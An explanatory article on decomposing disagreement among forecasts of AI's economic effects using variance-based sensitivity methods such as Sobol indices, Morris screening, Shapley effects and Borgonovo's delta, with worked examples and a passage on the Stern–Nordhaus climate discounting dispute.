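# Decomposing disagreement in AI impact forecasts with global sensitivity analysis

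## What does it mean to decompose a disagreement about AI's effects?

Global sensitivity analysis is a set of methods for finding which of a model's assumptions account for the spread in its results. An analyst varies all the inputs together, each over its whole range, and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. Climate economists have used these methods for years on models of what global warming will cost. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy and human safety differ by orders of magnitude, and the same methods can in principle show how much of that disagreement comes from each source, such as different views of what AI will be able to do or how fast firms will adopt it.

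Forecasts of AI's effects are easiest to compare on economic growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), is a productivity gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Estimates from banks and international bodies are mostly higher. In 2024 the Bank for International Settlements gave a range of estimates from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and Goldman Sachs's figure is at the top of that range. Two estimates are far higher than the other twelve, which are all 2.8 or lower. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives growth of 18 percent a year once machines can do every task that people do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all human work.) GATE, a model from the research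 institute Epoch AI, gives 30 percent a year with its default settings.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, runs three sets of inputs through the same equations. US growth in 2030 comes out at 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent, depending on the inputs, compared with 2 percent without AI.

Part of this range arises because the numbers describe different things. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, while other forecasters mean output per worker or gross domestic product (GDP). The choice of measure can change the figure by a factor of about two: in the mildest of the three 2026 scenarios, TFP is 0.7 percent higher by 2030 and GDP is 1.6 percent higher. Timing matters more. Acemoglu forecasts a single decade, whereas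 the 18 percent is a steady state that an economy reaches after full automation, so a person could accept both numbers without contradiction. A model's output is also not always its builder's forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has written that he does not personally expect 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years, a remark that Cunningham quotes beside the model's result.

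### The chain from capability to harm

Real differences of opinion remain after those corrections. They can arise at several points, because a forecast of AI's effects depends on a chain of judgments: what AI systems will be able to do (capability), how widely people and firms will use them (adoption), what that use will do to output, jobs and wages (economic effect), and what damage will come with it, from lost livelihoods to human extinction (harm). Anton Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that there is no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

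Two people can agree about one link and disagree about the next. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. People also disagree about how long the economic change will lag the capability. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

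One person can also change their view about one link without changing it about another. The updated text of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, had arrived faster than he expected when he made his estimate. He maintained that adoption in production was still slow.

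Harm is the link least closely tied to the others. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has said that he mainly expects growth of about 5 percent a year until then. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares this path with Acemoglu's small gain and the climb to 18 percent. Yudkowsky's growth forecast falls between the two. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risk out of their model, so someone can agree with any of their scenarios without taking a view on that risk. Harm can also bypass some links because, as Sarma and colleagues note, a dangerous capability can have consequences before anyone deploys it widely.

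The first three links roughly multiply, and this makes disagreements hard to apportion. In the modest 2026 scenario, AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, people use it in 20 percent of the cases where they could, and the gain each time is 0.30 in logarithms, or about 35 percent. In the extreme scenario the three numbers are 50 percent, 60 percent and 0.80. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison tool, multiplies each set by labour's 60 percent share of income to approximate the total TFP gain by 2030:

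- Modest: 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.72 percent
- Extreme: 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4 percent

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, yet the results differ by a factor of twenty. Starting from the modest case, raising only the share of tasks gives 1.8 percent, raising only adoption gives about 2.2 percent, and raising only the gain per use gives about 1.9 percent. These three increases add up to 3.7 points, but the gap between the scenarios is 13.7. The other ten points appear only when at least two inputs change together, so they can't be credited to capability or adoption alone. Any method that tests assumptions one by one from a modest starting point will miss most of the difference between these two scenarios.

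### Parameters, structure and integrated assessment models

The inputs in that calculation are parameters, which are numbers that a model takes as given, such as the share of tasks AI can perform. People can disagree about the parameters or about the model structure, which is the model's equations and causal links.

Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disagree about parameters. They use the same formula, a product of four numbers, but with different inputs. In the MIT Stone Center's comparison, Acemoglu's inputs give 0.07 points a year and Aghion and Bunel's give 0.68. Better evidence on a few quantities could settle this disagreement without either side having to change the other's view of how the economy works.

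A model's structure can greatly change its growth forecast, as two runs of Korinek and Suh's model show. In the model, machines can take over a task once computing power reaches the complexity that the task demands. In one run, complexity has no upper limit, so some work always stays with people, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output then grows at about 2 percent a year. In the other run, complexity has a limit that machines reach in 20 years, and growth settles at 18 percent. Both runs use the same starting capital stock, the same rate at which people discount the future and the same values for the other common parameters.

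The algebra behind the two results is short. With some tasks always left over, and automation slow enough that capital can keep pace, the long-run growth rate is

$$\frac{\lambda g}{1-\sigma} = \frac{0.01}{1-0.5} = 2\%,$$

where $\lambda g$ is the yearly rate of automation and $\sigma$ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. After full automation it is

$$\frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 18\%,$$

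where $A$ is the productivity of capital, $\rho$ the discount rate, $\delta$ the rate at which capital wears out and $\eta$ a measure of how much people dislike uneven consumption. The two expressions have no parameter in common. An analyst who studied only the first case would conclude that the speed of automation matters a great deal for long-run growth, and an analyst who studied only the second would conclude that it does not matter at all. Both would be correct about the case they had studied. (The line between structure and parameter is partly the modeller's choice, since one could write "complexity has a limit" as a switch that takes the value 0 or 1. But somebody has to think of adding the switch.)

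Many of the models in this debate, and nearly all in the climate debate, are integrated assessment models (IAMs). An IAM joins an economy to another system, such as the climate or AI development, so that each affects the other. The best known in climate economics is William Nordhaus's DICE. In DICE, economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. GATE has a similar loop, in which output pays for computing power, computing power trains AI systems that take over tasks, and automation raises output. Acemoglu's formula has no such loop, so it is not an IAM.

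Assumptions from one model are also reused in others. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) combines AI, economic growth and the climate in one integrated assessment model. It bases AI's effect on productivity on Acemoglu's estimate, which was chosen as a cautious figure. Its climate results therefore depend partly on a disputed question in growth economics.

### Splitting the variance

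Uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that one forecaster thinks possible, and disagreement is the difference between the forecasts of different people or models. The two are easy to confuse because a chart of many forecasts looks much like one person's wide range, but either can exist without the other. If several economists all say "somewhere between 1 and 10 percent", they are very uncertain but don't disagree, whereas if each is sure of a different number, they disagree without being uncertain.

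A survey by Korinek and colleagues comes close to the second situation. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, how independently it will work and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. They turned each person's answers into parameters and ran them through the model. For the middle half of the 3,259 people who answered everything, the model put GDP in 2030 between 3 and 19 percent higher than it would be without AI. That spread comes entirely from disagreement about parameters, because each respondent contributed one set of numbers and the equations never changed. The calculation does not include how unsure each respondent felt.

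When forecasters give whole probability distributions, the law of total variance separates the two. Let $Y$ be the growth rate and $F$ a forecaster whom one picks at random from the group. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid F)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid F]).$$

The first term on the right, the average of the forecasters' own variances, measures uncertainty. The second, the variance of their central forecasts, measures disagreement.

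Suppose two equally weighted forecasters expect growth of 2 percent and 4 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each forecaster's variance is 1, and the average of the two, which measures their uncertainty, is also 1. The central forecasts average 3 percent and each lies 1 point from that, so the variance due to disagreement is 1 as well. The total variance is the sum of the two parts, which is 2. If the forecasters came to share a central forecast of 3 percent but neither became more certain, half of the variance would remain.

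Disagreement's share of the variance depends on both disagreement and uncertainty. If the same two forecasters become more confident, with standard deviations of 0.5, uncertainty falls to 0.25 and disagreement makes up 80 percent of a smaller total, although neither central forecast has moved. A finding that most of the variance is disagreement can therefore mean that people are far apart or merely that they are confident. Experts who state ranges that are too narrow will raise disagreement's share.

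The result also depends on which forecasts are included. Three of the published figures, 0.07, 0.68 and 1.5 points a year, have a variance of about 0.34 if treated as central forecasts of AI's addition to growth. Adding the 18 percent figure raises the variance to about 56, so a decomposition of the larger set would mostly explain why one forecast is so high. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences, adding the fourth forecast only slightly more than doubles the variance, and Acemoglu's 0.07 is about as far from the middle as the 18 is. Both scales are valid, but the choice between them comes before the analysis and can change its result. A finance ministry probably cares about points of growth, while someone trying to understand the models may care more about ratios.

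Analysts can also divide the same total by link of the chain or by individual parameter. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of growth forecasts to three disputes: which tasks AI can take over, how much institutions slow adoption, and whether AI can automate innovation itself. It doesn't estimate how much each dispute contributes. If innovation accounted for most of the spread, better surveys of how many firms use AI would leave the forecasters almost as far apart. A variance decomposition supplies these weights. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for example, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts differ more over what highly capable AI would do to the economy than over how soon it will come. Such weights show which few assumptions to debate or study first. Sarma and colleagues call for sensitivity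 analyses of the influential AI forecasting models partly for this reason, and add that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. Variance in a growth forecast can reflect differences over facts or theories, but officials who accept the same forecast can still want different policies because their values differ.

A decomposition doesn't show who is right. In the example of the two forecasters, the split is half and half whether growth turns out to be 2 percent, 4 percent or something else. An assumption that everyone shares adds nothing to the variance, even if it is wrong, and neither does a factor the modeller leaves out. Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid advances in robotics from all three of their scenarios, so an analysis of the differences between those scenarios would give robotics a weight of zero.

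## How do variance-based sensitivity indices work?

The simplest way to test a model's assumptions is to change one input at a time. An analyst sets every input to a central value, moves one to the bottom and then the top of its range, records the output each time, and returns it to its central value before trying the next. Analysts usually show the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top.

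The productivity calculation of Korinek and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. Written as a formula, the TFP gain by 2030 is

$$Y = 0.6 \times m \times d \times a,$$

where $m$ is the share of tasks that AI affects, $d$ is adoption, $a$ is the gain per use and 0.6 is labour's share of income. The formula is close to the full model: in the middle scenario it gives 3.2 percent, and the full model gives 2.9. Between the modest and extreme scenarios $m$ runs from 0.2 to 0.5, $d$ from 0.2 to 0.6 and $a$ from 0.30 to 0.80. With all three at their midpoints the gain is 4.62 percent. Changing one at a time from there gives:

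- Share of tasks: 2.64 to 6.60 percent
- Adoption: 2.31 to 6.93 percent
- Gain per use: 2.52 to 6.72 percent

Adoption has the longest bar, though not by much. An analyst who read the uncertainty off these bars would report a range of about 2.3 to 6.9 percent, which leaves out both the modest result of 0.72 percent and the extreme one of 14.4 percent. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, about 28 percent of them give a result outside that range.

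The bars are too short because the effect of each input depends on the others. Ten extra percentage points of adoption add 0.36 points to the gain when the other two inputs have their modest values, and 2.4 points when they have their extreme values. A one-at-a-time analysis measures each input's effect at only one setting of the others.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show that the problem gets worse as inputs are added. The possible combinations of three inputs form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25 percent of the equivalent cube, so the test misses at least 99.75 percent of the possible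 combinations.

Many researchers still change one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Of these, 34 percent changed one input at a time and 41 percent used a global method. In the remaining 25 percent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. In economics and finance, eight of 18 papers changed one input at a time and five used a global method.

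It is harder to tell how many of these papers are wrong, because changing one input at a time is fine if the model is linear, and many papers don't make clear whether theirs is. Saltelli and colleagues give a headline figure of 42 percent for papers that explore the inputs inadequately, but their estimates range from just over 20 percent on the most generous reading to 65 percent on the harshest. The papers are also about a decade old. Part of the appeal of changing one input at a time is that the results are easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the input that changed. Researchers may also avoid global analysis because it can produce a range so wide that they don't want to publish it.

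### Sobol's decomposition

Most global analyses use a decomposition that the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol published in the early 1990s. It splits a model into a constant, a piece for each input alone, a piece for each pair of inputs, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots k}(x_1,\dots,x_k).$$

Here $f_0$ is the average output. The piece $f_i$ is the average output at a given value of input $i$, with the other inputs varying, minus $f_0$. The pair piece $f_{ij}$ is the average output at given values of both $i$ and $j$, minus $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$.

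To use this on the productivity formula, one has to give each input a probability distribution. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so assume for illustration that each input is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and that the three are independent. In percentage points, the constant is then 4.62 and the single pieces are

$$f_m = 13.2\,(m-0.35), \qquad f_d = 11.55\,(d-0.40), \qquad f_a = 8.4\,(a-0.55).$$

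The interaction term between the share of tasks and adoption is $33\,(m-0.35)(d-0.40)$. It is positive when both inputs are above average or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below.

When the inputs are independent, the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Here the output variance is 4.88 (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). The share of tasks contributes 1.31, adoption 1.78, the gain per use 1.47 and all the interactions together 0.33. These figures sum to 4.89 because of rounding.

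The first-order index of an input is its own piece's share of the total:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator has the same form as the disagreement term in the law of total variance, with an input in place of the forecaster. For the productivity formula, the indices are 0.27 for the share of tasks, 0.36 for adoption and 0.30 for the gain per use. They add up to 0.93, so interactions account for the other 7 percent of the variance.

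An input's first-order index is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall if one could fix that input at its true value (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021, *sensobol*). This fraction is an average over the values the input might have, and learning a particular value can increase the variance. Learning that adoption will be 0.6 would raise the variance from 4.88 to 6.45, because high adoption magnifies the remaining uncertainty about the other two inputs. Learning that it will be 0.2 would cut the variance to 0.72. Averaged over the whole range, the variance left after learning adoption is 3.11, 36 percent less than 4.88. Learning even the most influential of the three inputs would therefore leave a typical standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 before.

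The total index adds the interactions. It is the share of variance that involves an input in any way:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)} = 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{\sim i}])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $i$. In words, it is the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew everything but that input. The total indices in the example are 0.31, 0.41 and 0.35. They add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both of their totals.

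A high first-order index marks an input that is worth studying first. If an input's total index is near zero, analysts can fix it at any value in its range with little effect on the output. A low first-order index is not enough to justify this. For example, suppose a model multiplies two inputs, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Knowing one of them doesn't change the expected output, which is zero either way, so both first-order indices are zero, even though both total indices are 1.

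In principle, one could calculate every term of the decomposition, but a model with $k$ inputs has $2^k-1$ terms, which is seven for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. The two indices are a compromise. They show how much each input matters alone and with its interactions included, but not which other inputs it interacts with.

### Why the interactions look so small

An interaction share of 7 percent is consistent with the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios, even though interactions account for ten of the 13.7 points when one starts from the modest values. Interactions are what remains after one counts the separate effects, and those effects are much smaller at the bottom of the ranges than in the middle. Measured from the midpoints, the separate effects shown by the three bars of the tornado plot add up to 12.8 points, which leaves only 0.9 for interactions.

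Sobol's decomposition needs no starting point because it averages over all combinations of input values. Few of these combinations are near the two extreme corners. In most, a high value of one input goes with a middling or low value of another, and the interactions stay small.

Another way round the problem is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The extreme result is twenty times the modest one, and

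$$\ln 20 = \ln 2.5 + \ln 3 + \ln 2.67 = 0.92 + 1.10 + 0.98.$$

The share of tasks accounts for about 31 percent of the gap between the two forecasts in logarithms, adoption for 37 percent and the gain per use for 33 percent, with no contribution from interactions. Splitting the variance of $\ln Y$ over the whole ranges instead gives 28, 40 and 32 percent, respectively. By each measure, adoption contributes the most and the share of tasks the least, but the three are close. No single fact about AI would settle most of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios, at least while all three ranges are this wide.

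### Estimating the indices

A few lines of algebra give the indices for a product of three numbers. Most models are too complicated for that, so analysts estimate the indices by running the model many times on randomly chosen inputs. Applying the definitions directly would take more runs than necessary, because each value of each input would need its own batch of runs to average over. The usual method uses only two tables of inputs.

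The analyst draws two independent tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and one column per input. Each row is a complete set of inputs for one run. For each input $i$, the analyst makes a hybrid table $A_B^{(i)}$ by copying $A$ and replacing column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. The analyst then runs the model on every row of every table.

A row of $A$ and the matching row of the hybrid differ in one input only, so the difference in their outputs comes from that input. A formula by Jansen turns these differences into the total index:

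$$T_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v - f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

Suppose one row of $A$ has a task share of 0.30, adoption of 0.50 and a gain of 0.40, which gives a productivity gain of 3.6 percent. If adoption in the matching row of $B$ is 0.25, the hybrid row gives 1.8 percent. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, and half the squared difference is 1.62. Over many rows, this quantity averages near 2.02. Dividing that average by the variance of 4.88 gives a total index for adoption of 0.41.

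For the first-order index the comparison is between the hybrid and $B$. Their matching rows have only input $i$ in common, so if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, that input must be the reason. One common estimator is

$$S_i \approx \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(B)_v\left[f(A_B^{(i)})_v - f(A)_v\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

With $k$ hybrids and the two original tables, the analysis takes $N(k+2)$ runs. One simulation in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) has nine inputs and tables of 4,096 rows, so it needs 45,056 runs.

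The sampling design and the choice of formula affect how quickly the estimates converge. Analysts often draw the tables from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling would. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2020) tested designs with more than two base tables and found that two worked better. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total index on randomly generated models with between three and 100 inputs and various input distributions. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate, and several others were much less accurate.

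### Screening and emulators for slow models

If one run takes a minute, 45,056 runs take a month. Screening can identify unimportant inputs with fewer runs, so that they can be discarded before the full analysis. Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, changes one input at a time from many different starting points. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) describes the method and improves it.

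The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1, then picks a random starting point and moves each input once, in random order, by a step $\Delta$. Each move gives an elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the step:

$$\mathrm{EE}_i = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

Each such path takes $k+1$ model runs, and analysts typically use 10 to 50 paths. Morris recorded the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects. A large mean indicates an influential input. A large standard deviation indicates that the input's effect varies across the input space, either because the model responds nonlinearly to that input or because the input interacts with others.

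In the productivity formula, the elementary effect of adoption ranges from 1.4 points when the other inputs are at their lowest to 9.6 points when they are at their highest. The mean is 4.6, the same as the length of adoption's bar in the tornado plot. Unlike the tornado plot, the standard deviation of about 1.7 also shows that adoption's effect depends on the values of the other inputs.

An important input can look unimportant under Morris's mean if it raises the output in some places and lowers it in others, because the effects cancel. Campolongo and colleagues instead average the absolute values of the effects. They also generate 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and keep the few that lie furthest apart, which improves coverage of the input space without adding model runs. On a test function with 20 inputs, ten paths took 210 runs, compared with the 21,504 they used to estimate total indices.

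Using absolute values also makes it possible to vary a whole group of inputs together, such as every parameter that describes AI capability. In the hardest of three tests, where each group mixed important and unimportant inputs, the method correctly showed that the groups were of similar importance but got their exact order wrong. This is roughly what to expect from screening, which is good for deciding which inputs to drop but less good for determining whether an input accounts for 30 or 40 percent of the variance.

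The other remedy is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of a slow model. The analyst runs the real model on a limited set of well-spread inputs, fits the emulator to the results, checks its predictions against further runs, and then uses it in place of the model in the two-table scheme. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, use kriging, also known as Gaussian process regression. Kriging predicts the output at an untried point from the results at nearby points and estimates its own error, which grows with distance from the points already tried. They found that it gave precise estimates of the indices with a reasonable amount of computation.

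Emulators work best when the output changes smoothly, but some AI growth models contain a switch, such as the limit on task complexity in Korinek and Suh's model. A smooth emulator fitted across that switch would predict growth rates between 2 and 18 percent that the model never produces. Fitting a separate emulator on each side of the switch would be safer.

### An index describes the ranges as well as the model

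Suppose that better data narrowed the range for adoption in 2030 to between 0.35 and 0.45. The average is still 0.40 and the formula is the same, but the indices change a great deal:

| Input | First-order, original ranges | Total, original ranges | First-order, adoption narrowed | Total, adoption narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Adoption | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
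| Gain per use | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Adoption drops from first place to a distant last. It now contributes little to the spread, but an extra ten points of adoption would still add as much to productivity as before. The indices of the other two inputs rise, although their ranges are the same, because each index is a share of the total variance, which has fallen from 4.88 to 2.99.

A published index such as "adoption accounts for 36 percent of the variance" depends on a formula and on the ranges someone chose for its three inputs. Two analysts who use the same model can disagree in good faith about which input matters most, because one of them thinks adoption is easy to forecast and gives it a narrow range. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width, and Puy, Becker and colleagues cite evidence that changing the input distributions can overturn the ranking of the inputs.

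It also matters whether the ranges express one forecaster's uncertainty or the disagreement among several. The calculation is the same either way, so the indices alone won't show which one an analyst has measured.

### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

Everything so far assumes that the inputs are independent, which is doubtful for AI forecasts. Someone who expects very capable systems will probably also expect people to use them more and to gain more from each use. Korinek and colleagues raise all three inputs together from one scenario to the next. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that inputs taken from observed data, which would include survey answers, are almost never independent.

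In the extreme case, the inputs keep their original ranges but move together perfectly, so a forecaster who is 40 percent of the way up one range is 40 percent of the way up the other two. The variance of the productivity gain rises from 4.88 to about 15.6, because high values now always occur together. Any one input determines the other two and therefore the output, so every first-order index is 1 and their sum is 3. Yet every total index is 0, because knowing two inputs fixes the third. Under the usual interpretation, the first-order indices imply that each input explains all of the variance, while the total indices imply that each can be ignored.

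The two-table scheme also fails when the inputs are correlated. Its hybrid rows would pair a low share of tasks with high adoption, which cannot occur if the two inputs always move together. If the correlation is weaker, such pairs do occur, but less often than in the sample, so the estimates apply to a population of forecasters that doesn't exist.

When inputs are dependent, the first-order index is still the expected fall in output variance from learning an input, but part of that fall comes from information the input carries about the other inputs. The indices can therefore no longer be treated as shares of the total variance.

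Shapley effects restore the shares. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's earnings fairly among members who contribute more together than apart. Here the team members are inputs and the earnings are explained variance. Imagine learning the inputs one after another and noting how much the explained variance rises at each step. An input's Shapley effect is its average contribution over every possible order:

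$$Sh_i = \sum_{u \subseteq \sim i} \frac{(k-|u|-1)!\,|u|!}{k!}\,\left[c(u\cup\{i\})-c(u)\right], \qquad c(u)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_u])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $u$ is the set of inputs already known and $|u|$ is how many there are.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. With independent inputs, they divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so an input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. For the productivity formula with its original ranges, the effects are 0.29 for the share of tasks, 0.39 for adoption and 0.32 for the gain per use. If any one input determines the other two, each effect is exactly one third, because the first input learned explains all the variance and each input comes first in a third of the orders.

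An equal split is reasonable if nobody can tell the inputs apart by looking at the forecasts. It also shows the method's main drawback, that an input can receive a share of the variance through correlation alone. Owen and Prieur give the example of a model whose output equals its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the second still receives a Shapley effect of $\rho^2/2$, which is 32 percent of the variance when the correlation is 0.8. A large Shapley effect for adoption could therefore mean that adoption drives the forecasts, or that people who are optimistic about adoption are also optimistic about something else that drives them.

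Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. Ten inputs have 1,023 non-empty subsets and over 3.6 million orders. Iooss and Prieur describe an algorithm that samples orders at random instead of going through them all, and they combine the effects with an emulator when the model is slow. The analyst also has to specify how the inputs are correlated, which is often harder to find out than their ranges.

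### Heavy tails and Borgonovo's delta

All these measures divide up variance, which gives great weight to rare, extreme results. Puy and colleagues warn in *sensobol* that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. Forecasts of AI and growth can have both features. If the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite and the indices are undefined.

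Suppose that growth in some future year will be about 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point from ordinary causes, and that there is a 1 percent chance of full automation, which would add 16 points. The ordinary causes contribute a variance of 1, and the chance of automation contributes $0.01\times0.99\times16^2$, or about 2.5. Automation therefore accounts for 72 percent of the variance, even though there is a 99 percent chance that it won't happen, and learning that it won't would barely change the forecast.

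Moment-independent measures compare whole distributions instead of variances. The best known is Emanuele Borgonovo's delta. As Iooss and Prieur describe it, delta measures the area by which the output's probability density shifts when one learns an input:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{X_i}\!\left[\int \left|f_Y(y)-f_{Y\mid X_i}(y)\right|\,dy\right].$$

Delta is 0 if learning the input never changes the distribution of the output, and it cannot exceed 1. In the growth example, the delta of full automation is only about 0.02. Both numbers are correct. Someone preparing for an economic upheaval has good reason to care about the 72 percent, while the 0.02 is probably more useful to someone drawing up next year's budget.

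Another advantage of delta for AI forecasts is that it stays the same whether one measures growth in percentage points or in logarithms. But estimating a whole density usually takes more runs than estimating a variance. The deltas of different inputs also don't add up to 1, so an analyst can use them to rank the sources of a disagreement but not to say what share of it each one causes.

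## What did sensitivity analysis reveal about climate-economy models?

In 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the UK government that called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Nordhaus, using his model DICE, recommended cuts that began small and grew slowly. Much of the difference came from the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists shrink future losses to express them in today's money. *Debating Climate Economics*, a report on Stern and his critics, quotes Nordhaus blaming Stern's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting".

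Economists usually build the rate from the Ramsey formula:

$$r = \rho + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the growth of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, $\rho$, is how much less a loss counts just because it happens later. The parameter $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if $\eta$ is 2, a quarter as much.

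Stern set $\rho$ at 0.1 percent a year, which the economist John Quiggin explains in *Sensitivity analysis* (2006) is just enough to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer the loss. With $\eta$ at 1 and growth of about 1.3 percent, Stern's discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus set $\rho$ at 1.5 percent and $\eta$ at 1.5 or 2, depending on the version of his model. With growth of 2 percent, those values give a discount rate of 4.5 or 5.5 percent. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues put his rate at 5 percent in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (2014).

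A loss of $1,000 that occurs 100 years from now has a present value of $1{,}000/1.014^{100}$, or $249, at Stern's rate and $7.60 at 5 percent. Two people who agreed about the physical damage but used these two rates would disagree by a factor of 33 about how much to spend today to prevent it.

Quiggin calls pure time preference the crucial parameter in the Stern Review, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. Stern's $\rho$ has a large effect only if $\eta$ doesn't rise to offset it. Nordhaus combined Stern's value of 0.1 percent with an $\eta$ of 2, which kept the interest rate in his model at 5 percent, in line with the returns investors actually earn. According to Anderson and colleagues, this raised the social cost of carbon (the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions), but only to about a tenth of the figure the Stern Review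 implies.

Other economists thought both camps were too confident. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, agreed that Stern's formal result depended mainly on a very low discount rate, but added that economists know much less than they suppose about which rate is right. Hourcade, Ambrosi and Dumas (2012), in *Beyond the Stern Review*, thought the discounting debate raised real ethical issues but drew attention away from other factors that determine the damage.

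Sensitivity analysis could have shown how much each of these mattered. Stern's team and its critics tested their assumptions, but they changed only one input at a time. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres reviewed the exchange in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010) and, as Anderson and colleagues report, judged that such tests could not support the conclusions people drew from them.

The $1,000 loss shows why. Starting from Nordhaus's 5 percent discount rate, cutting $\rho$ from 1.5 to 0.1 raises the loss's present value by about $21. Starting from Stern's 1.4 percent, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1.5 lowers it by $186. Each side could honestly report a different effect from varying the same input over the same range.

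### Which inputs matter in DICE?

Nordhaus had run a similar test of DICE in 2008. He chose eight inputs that earlier work suggested were important and moved each by one to six standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues reexamined his results and found that the ranking of the inputs depends on how far they are moved. The social cost of carbon starts at $28.10 per ton of carbon. A change of one standard deviation in climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) raises it to $38.07, compared with $36.07 for productivity growth. At two standard deviations, productivity growth has the larger effect ($48.08 versus $46.44), but at three, climate sensitivity does again.

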